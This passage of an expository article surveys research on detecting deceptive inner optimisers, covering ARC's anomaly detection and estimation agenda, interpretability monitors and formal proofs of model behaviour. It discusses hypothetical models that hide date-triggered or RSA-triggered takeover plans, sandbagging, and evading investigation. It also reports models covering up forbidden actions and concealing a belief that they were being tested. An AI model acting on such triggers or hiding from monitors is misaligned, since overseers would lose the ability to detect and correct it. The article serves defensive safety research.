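The negative result doesn't directly apply to trained models either. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction, though a trained model could easily be obfuscated in a looser sense. A search spread across thousands of neurons might be unreadable in practice, even without cryptography.

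The defender in the game also only has to judge whether an answer is suspicious. A defender who rejects an altered decision tree has not found a search or an objective in it. A model may misbehave on rare inputs because of a fixed rule. Detecting the misbehaviour might be enough to prevent harm, but it wouldn't establish that the model contains an inner optimiser, let alone a small one.

### Watching the structure form

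Unlike the defender in the game, a real developer has access to the whole training process, which is a large advantage. Obfuscation hides how a finished circuit works, but someone who watched the obfuscator run would have seen the readable circuit that went into it. Similarly, a defender in the game who knew the secret information behind the function could easily detect the trigger.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did this work, has made this part of its plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher accepts that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if a model could be adversarially obfuscated. The researcher proposes monitoring training and recording each new structure as it enters the weights. ARC would use this record to improve its estimates of how often the model fails catastrophically.

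AlphaZero, an AI system that learned board games by playing against itself, illustrates what such a record might contain. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its network exactly. This description is very short, but running it means repeating all of the training. Longer descriptions might reproduce the network faster. The post suggests that a series of these descriptions, each longer and faster to run than the last, could capture the network's structure.

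This is a research direction and not yet a method. According to the post, ARC has no good way of encoding structure in general and does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. Continued failure to find one would be, in the post's words, "a huge red flag".

The circuit in the shortest-route network became compact so late that an overseer watching for a compact circuit would have noticed it long after the behaviour appeared. This suggests a practical difficulty for monitoring, which would have to recognise a search while it was still spread out and mixed with other computation.

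### Unfamiliar mechanisms

Another approach, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, is to record the kinds of reasoning behind a model's good behaviour in training, then raise an alarm when the model reaches an answer in a different way. Developers would not have to recognise a bad objective. Mark Xu of ARC described the idea to Daniel Filan in a 2023 interview on AXRP. A factory can reject widgets with unusual measurements without knowing what makes a widget bad, and Xu hopes to do the same for reasoning. This could work even if a model had tampered with every camera and sensor that would reveal the harm.

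Filan raised the case of a model that checks the date each day and plans to behave well until day 50, then take over. If training covers only the first 40 days, the model behaves perfectly throughout training, and on day 50 it carries out the plan it had all along. It isn't obvious that the takeover involves a new mechanism.

Xu answers that any full explanation of the model's good behaviour in training must mention the check. The model does no harm in training because the check always shows that day 50 has not arrived. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies and the detector raises an alarm, without having to predict what the model will do. A minimal circuit would have no such check, but an ordinary network may keep one that the detector can monitor.

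A rule that flags every such change would cause many false alarms. For example, a model whose training data contained only dates before 2024 would trigger it on the first day of 2024. Xu therefore separates two situations.

If new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, false alarms are manageable. After a million examples of good behaviour, something new should appear only about once in a million inputs. Developers can reduce the rate further by collecting more examples.

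If the world has changed, the detector has to distinguish novelties that matter from those that don't. Xu wants it to accept a model that uses the same method to add larger numbers than it has seen before. It should also accept an AI journalist that reports an unexpected coup in its usual way, but flag one that starts inventing facts. Filan objected that an AI commanding an army during a coup would have to think about new problems. If the detector's definition of familiar reasoning is broad enough to include this, it might also include "wait until a takeover is possible, then act". Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

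According to the 2026 post from ARC, three years later nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and there was no serious evidence for it. The post's author could not explain how such a detector would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it studies why models perform well.

### Reading the objective

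An overseer who finds a search procedure still has to work out what it searches for. This is harder if Wentworth's argument for general-purpose search is right, because a search that can serve many goals looks much the same whatever its goal. In Cheng and Zhang's transformer, the destination comes from the question, not from the components that follow links.

The mazes with a green arrow at the exit show why finding the objective's location may not be enough. Suppose that a model scores each square by

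score = a × (exit signal) + b × (arrow signal),

where each signal is 1 at the object and 0 elsewhere, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. In training, the arrow is always at the exit, so the exit scores 1 and every other square scores 0. Any other values of a and b that add up to 1 would give the same scores. When the arrow is somewhere else, the model prefers it by 0.9 to 0.1.

An overseer who can read the weights will find the numbers 0.1 and 0.9, but also needs to know which signal each one multiplies. The two signals are identical on training mazes, so the overseer cannot tell them apart by observing when they are active. The overseer has to separate the arrow from the exit, or trace each signal back to the shapes or colours that produce it. Both are easy here because the arrow is already a known possibility. With a large model, the overseer may not know which features to separate.

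A search's current objective may also be only a step towards another. For example, the deceptive model in Hubinger and colleagues' three-by-three grid first heads for corner A only so that it can pursue corner B later. Researchers who examined only the planning within the first episode would see a search for a route to A, which is what training rewards. The evidence of deception would be in the reasoning that selected A as the target, which could occur in another part of the network or at an earlier step.

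To show that a model has an objective, researchers need to change the options or the values and see whether the model's choices change as predicted. In the Sokoban experiments, researchers did this and got the network to choose a longer path. Finding a representation of value is not enough, because the network in the chess experiments often chose a move it rated lower than the correct one.

### Harmless parts

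Cammarata makes the clearest case for reading a network component by component, arguing that most individual neurons make sense, even in models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers had understood almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Nanda objected that a neuron with an innocent meaning could still take part in a harmful plan. Hindustan Times considers it too early to say whether Cammarata's approach will scale to the most capable models.

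The toy network of Hadad and colleagues shows that two components can together contain information that neither contains alone. One component holds x1 and another holds x1 ⊕ x2. If the two input bits are independent coin tosses, neither component alone gives any information about x2, but the two together determine it. Someone who inspected the components one at a time would conclude that neither had anything to do with x2.

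ARC's 2026 post makes the same point about deception. A single neuron cannot be deceptively aligned, but inspecting every neuron separately cannot show that the model isn't deceptive. The post suggests dividing the computation into pieces that are both simple and independent, so that they cannot combine to produce a bad outcome. Neurons aren't independent, because their activations are correlated.

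An inner optimiser is hard to recognise from a list of labelled parts, because labels such as "possible move", "wall" and "distance" would suit a search and a set of fixed rules equally well. Researchers have to show that the parts generate options, compare them and act on the result.

### Reading activity without a circuit

Leading laboratories have put less emphasis on complete explanations of networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. It now prioritises work that can improve safety immediately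 or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in practice. Lindsey mentions attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, which investigators need to explain.

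Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) find it easier to translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they use two copies of the model. One copy describes a set of activations in text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information about the activations.

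The method can show planning without identifying a planning circuit. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that, when Claude has to complete a couplet, the descriptions show it considering possible rhymes in advance. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A deceptive model's behaviour might depend on this kind of belief.

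The descriptions could still be wrong. Training does not directly reward them for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their case studies by independent methods. A description can also be accurate about information the model never uses, such as the information about rhymes that Ma and Rui found in several language models.

Anthropic already uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitors on models in use, but Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The best evidence that they can expose a bad objective comes from a test in which automated investigators examined a deliberately misaligned model. Investigators with the text descriptions did better than those without, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. The researchers could check the descriptions against the flaw they had put in the model, but they would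 have no such answer for an objective that nobody chose.

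## What a located circuit would let us bound

A developer who has located a search circuit knows where some of the model's computation happens, but not yet what the model will do. To bound the whole model's behaviour, the developer also needs a bound on what the circuit can output, a bound on what the rest of the model can add, and a stated range of inputs on which both bounds hold.

For example, a model might take a forbidden action whenever a certain score rises above 0. If the circuit contributes at most −2 to the score on every input in the range, and the rest of the network adds at most 1.5, the score never exceeds −0.5 and the model never takes the action. If the rest can add up to 3, the score could reach 1, and the developer can't guarantee that the model will avoid the action, however well they understand the circuit. The rest of the network also supplies the circuit's inputs, so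 the limit on the circuit has to hold for anything the rest can send it. Disabling the circuit doesn't remove the need for a limit on the rest of the network, because another part may produce the same action.

Engineers who verify neural networks already divide proofs in a similar way. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) replace a network with a smaller one that is easier to check. They need a proof that the smaller network never gives a forbidden output. For that to guarantee anything about the original network, they also need a proof that the smaller network's range of possible outputs always includes the original's output.

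Elboher and colleagues shrink a network by replacing some of its neurons with an interval. Suppose two neurons always output between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next neuron multiplies these outputs by 1 and 2 and adds the results. Without the two neurons, it receives an unknown amount between 1.2 and 1.8. A located circuit could serve as the smaller network, with intervals in place of the rest of the model. But intervals that replace most of a large model would probably be too wide to rule anything out. Elboher and colleagues call their method preliminary and have not yet evaluated it. Hadad and colleagues certified sub-circuits over ranges of inputs, but only in small networks and for images almost identical to the sampled ones.

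### Agreement and rare failures

Most of the evidence about sub-circuits consists of agreement rates on sampled inputs. Cheng and Zhang's eight-component sub-circuit gave the same answer as the whole transformer on 90.9% of long problems. Even if someone proved that the sub-circuit never fails, the transformer could still fail on the other 9.1%. To bound failures at one in a million this way, the sub-circuit would have to agree with the model on at least 99.9999% of inputs.

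Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million random samples with no failures. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing no failures in N samples would be (1 − 0.000001)^N, which falls to 5% when N is about three million. If one test fails, the same confidence takes about 4.7 million samples. Showing by sampling that a sub-circuit disagrees with the model on fewer than one in a million inputs takes just as many tests, so using the sub-circuit doesn't reduce the testing needed.

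These figures apply only to the distribution that the samples came from. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of ARC describes a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032, and misbehaves if it is. If one test input in a billion looks convincingly like 2032, three million tests have only a 0.3% chance of including one. When 2032 arrives, almost every input will meet the condition. Developers could write fake newspaper articles with later dates, but a capable model may detect inconsistencies and infer that it is being tested.

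### Why small size bounds so little

A small circuit is easier to check than a large one, but it may still have too many possible inputs to test. A circuit that reads 100 eight-bit numbers from other neurons in the network has about 10^241 possible inputs, even if it has only a few hundred gates.

A short description also does little to bound what a search can find. A simple chess program that tries every line of play might fit on a page. With 30 legal moves in each position, it checks 729 million lines to look six moves ahead. Changing the six to a ten barely lengthens the program but raises the number of lines to about 590 trillion.

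A circuit of fixed size limits how much search a network can do in one pass. The network in Vendrov's example performs at most 50 sequential steps per pass, but if it writes 10,000 tokens and reads them back, it can perform 500,000. If it can run code, it can also write a short search program and leave it running for hours on another computer, and a count of the network's gates would not include that work.

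Bounds on single passes also weaken when a model runs many times. If each pass has at most a one in a million chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of 10,000 passes goes wrong is up to 1%. Even this assumes the bound holds on text the model has written, which may look very different from the original inputs. Hilton accepts that a practical method would have to cover repeated passes and calls to tools such as Python, and describes this as "scarily ambitious".

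### Proofs built from explanations

A proof can cover a whole model if the developer's explanation of it is good enough. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) demonstrated this with 151 small transformers. Each reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all and find the true accuracy, which averages 99.92% across the models.

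The transformers have one layer and one attention head. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. This usually produces the largest number.

Each of their proofs has two parts. The first calculates a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its weights. The second is a general argument that this calculation gives a valid bound for any weights. The argument is short, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

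Running every input gives the exact accuracy but takes about 141 trillion operations. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. On the input 12, 31, 50, 7, both 12 and 31 can take attention away from 50. If the model answers correctly whenever only one of them is present, it also does so when both are, because an average of the two is no worse than the worse one alone. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

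Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation. They replace the parts of the model it leaves unexplained with the values that would most damage the model's performance, a method Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation".

| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
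| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for quantities that vary together | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate one path through the model, with crude limits on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The correction in the fourth row deals with a common reason that proofs guarantee less than they could. Suppose two quantities each vary between 0 and 10 but always add up to 10. A proof that takes the worst case of each one separately can guarantee only that the total is at least 0. In the last row, such losses leave a guarantee no better than random guessing, which would be right about 1.6% of the time.

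These proofs satisfy all three requirements, because they cover the whole model on every possible input. But even the 95.3% guarantee allows a failure rate of 4.7%, which is 47,000 times one in a million. At a given proof length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method as a test of any mechanistic explanation, since a good explanation should give a short proof of a tight bound.

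Errors that nobody can explain are the main obstacle to larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how they build up from layer to layer. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single list of features. The error after each layer is at most

K × (error after the previous layer) + (new error in this layer),

where K is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after 12 layers is about 41. If K is 1, it is only 0.12. The actual errors may largely cancel, but a proof can't assume this without a reason.

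Previously, researchers had to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a procedure that could turn any crosscoder into a proof. Some of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the proof accounts for only the strongest of them. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30% of the total effect on a neuron. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the model's activity. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but still vacuous for the whole model.

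### Estimates and the no-coincidence principle

A proof has to allow for the worst case wherever it has no explanation. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might instead make assumptions about typical cases. ARC, which funded their project, centres its research on estimates based on such assumptions.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18. Finding that by direct sampling would take around 10^18 samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million. Without a proof of independence, we can prove only that the catastrophe has a probability of at most one in a million, because the three conditions might always occur together. The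 estimate of 10^−18 is a trillion times lower than this bound, and it would be too low by that factor if the conditions did always occur together.

ARC trusts such estimates because of the *no-coincidence principle*, a name Christiano credits to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Under this principle, if something happens that a simple estimate makes extremely unlikely, there is a structural reason for it. For instance, a reversible circuit on four bits shuffles the 16 possible inputs, and a random shuffle leaves all of them in place about once in 21 trillion times. If a large circuit changes nothing, there is probably an explanation, such as a second half that undoes the first.

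This is a conjecture about mathematics in general and is hard to state precisely. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a certain kind of wide neural network as a test case for a formal version of it. The network's outputs for different inputs are almost independent, so a striking pattern in them would need an explanation.

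ARC illustrates its style of estimate with a problem in number theory. Let λ(i) be +1 if the number i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(10) is +1 because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) is −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The problem is to estimate the average of λ over all numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion).

Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds 520 values of +1 and 480 of −1, which sum to 40. A sampling estimate of the average is 40 divided by 1,000, or 0.04, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A mechanistic estimate instead assumes that the values are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The unchecked values then have an expected total of zero, whatever the checked ones are, so the estimate is 40 divided by 2^30, or about 0.00000004. If the assumptions are right, the true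 average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, so the mechanistic estimate is far more accurate.

When ARC wrote about these assumptions, mathematicians had proved the first but not the second, though ARC noted that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. A mechanistic estimate can rely on unproved assumptions, but it can be badly wrong if they are false. ARC holds that some further argument would then explain the failure, and that the estimator could take that argument into account.

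### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC adopted a more precise goal, which it calls the *matching sampling principle*. According to *Competing with sampling*, every network architecture should have an estimator that can match random sampling, given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's list of weights. For any tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three conditions.

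- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its average squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling would achieve with that many runs.
- It is mechanistic, so it never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator can take as long as about 10,000 runs and must usually come within about 1% of a standard deviation of the right answer. It must also answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, because the explanation could just contain the answer to a single question.

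ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the intended meaning is fairly clear. Suppose an estimator has a reason to predict that a network's average output is 0, and then finds that the output is 1 on 100 of the 2^n inputs. Its new estimate should be 100/2^n, because it has information about only those 100 inputs. If the network always outputs 1, an explanation of why would justify an estimate of 1.

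The principle requires only that an estimator match sampling, because some networks have little structure to exploit. ARC hopes an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

An explanation wouldn't help developers who couldn't find it. A second version of the principle therefore adds an algorithm that builds the explanation by monitoring training. The algorithm would need about as much computation as the training itself.

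None of this requires the dangerous part of a model to be small. The explanation may be as large as the network and as hard for a person to read. The estimator can return the probability of a specified event without identifying any part of the network as an optimiser.

### Random networks

ARC's best results so far are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network from its weights, without running it on any input. They use cumulants, numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first is the mean, the second gives the variance and the covariances between neurons, and higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

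The method, called cumulant propagation, works through the network one layer at a time.

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. It uses the weights to calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums that enter the next layer.
3. It estimates how that layer's activation function changes them.
4. It repeats these steps up to the output and reports the estimated mean.

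If a neuron's two inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and it adds 3 times one to 4 times the other, the sum has variance 9 + 16 = 25 and standard deviation 5. If the neuron then replaces negative sums with 0, its mean output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. This calculation is exact for a neuron in the first layer. In later layers, the inputs no longer follow a normal distribution exactly, so the method has to track higher cumulants or accept some error.

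Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small error, a version of the method beats sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and its result holds on average over random networks, not for each one. In experiments on networks of width 256, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

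The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. In one test, the rare event was an output above a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sampling runs, the method had an error of under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. That many sampling runs would usually produce no such event.

ARC has since offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimators, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The networks in the first phase had 32 layers, and a participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, describes methods that propagate cumulants as "closed as a competitor" at that depth. ARC has also matched sampling on several problems outside neural networks, including random logic formulas and random matrices, according to *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*.

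### Trained networks

Random weights contain no inner optimiser to worry about. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is much harder, is to update the estimate as training changes the weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only low-order ones would miss them. ARC hopes that an explanation could identify which high-order cumulants matter. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on networks with one hidden layer and a trained output layer, but not a full solution.

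Evidence from trained language models is less encouraging. Hilton describes tests on transformers with one to four layers, where the rare event was a certain token being the model's top prediction. Its probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method had enough computation for about 100,000 runs.

The best method that used the models' internal activity split the activity from each run into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turns 100,000 runs into 10 billion artificial ones, on the assumption that the two parts are independent. The method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which needs no explanation of the model. Importance sampling draws inputs that are more likely to cause the event, then corrects for the bias.

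### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, doubts that its estimates will become useful. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he imagines a model that misbehaves if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000 and the properties are independent, all three appear together in about eight prompts out of a trillion. If the same prompts tend to have all three, the true rate could be up to 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on the people who write the prompts, so no analysis of the model can reveal it.

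ARC first answered that an estimate need only be as good as what the model itself "knows" about such correlations, but Matolcsi could not work out what this meant. ARC's later, clearer answer is to learn about the inputs from samples and analyse only the model mechanistically. The inputs can be sampled because nothing has shaped the world's prompts to fool developers, whereas training may have shaped the model to look good to them. Matolcsi's example would then be an ordinary statistical problem, though three million prompts might still not include one with all three properties.

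A related difficulty is that developers have to supply a distribution of inputs on which the model has some chance of misbehaving. Randomising the details of fake news articles from 2032 might produce a few that the model treats as real. But a model could instead misbehave only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Any distribution that developers can write down gives the right factors a probability too close to zero to affect training. Hilton suggests that an estimator might accept a distribution defined by a condition, such as "inputs that pass this check", even if nobody can produce an example. Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution to the RSA case.

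He also asks for the probability that a chatbot, after a prompt of ten random words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". He thinks a reliable estimate is impossible because the chatbot could reach that ending in so many ways. At the time, ARC's practical method still performed worse than importance sampling. The later results on random networks address part of this complaint, since they include accurate probability estimates for events too rare to sample, but they don't show that the same is possible for a language model.

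Another of his posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, raises the problem that an explanation has to cover the model's plan to deceive, even though the plan contributes nothing to its performance in training. The explanation's length is limited, so it can't also cover the countless other details that contribute nothing either. In a 2026 comment on the post, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that ARC's answers had become clearer and "much bolder".

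### Christiano's odds

Christiano became ARC's executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals are to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't.

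The plan depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. Mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood almost every surprising result of this kind, and he sees neural networks as more complicated but not different in nature. The second is that explaining a network's behaviour isn't much harder than finding the network by training, which he thinks is less likely than not. He says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

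In the comments, Christiano considers a chess program that sometimes chooses not to play well. A successful estimator would report a lower chance of winning in those games, without ever reporting that the program isn't trying, because a correct explanation has to include whatever makes the program try. Developers could similarly estimate the probability that an investigation would find something terribly wrong, which should rise sharply when a model begins a takeover. This would fail if the model could ensure that the investigation found nothing, a case Christiano regards as unsolved.

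He thinks the work is worth doing at these odds because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 2%, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
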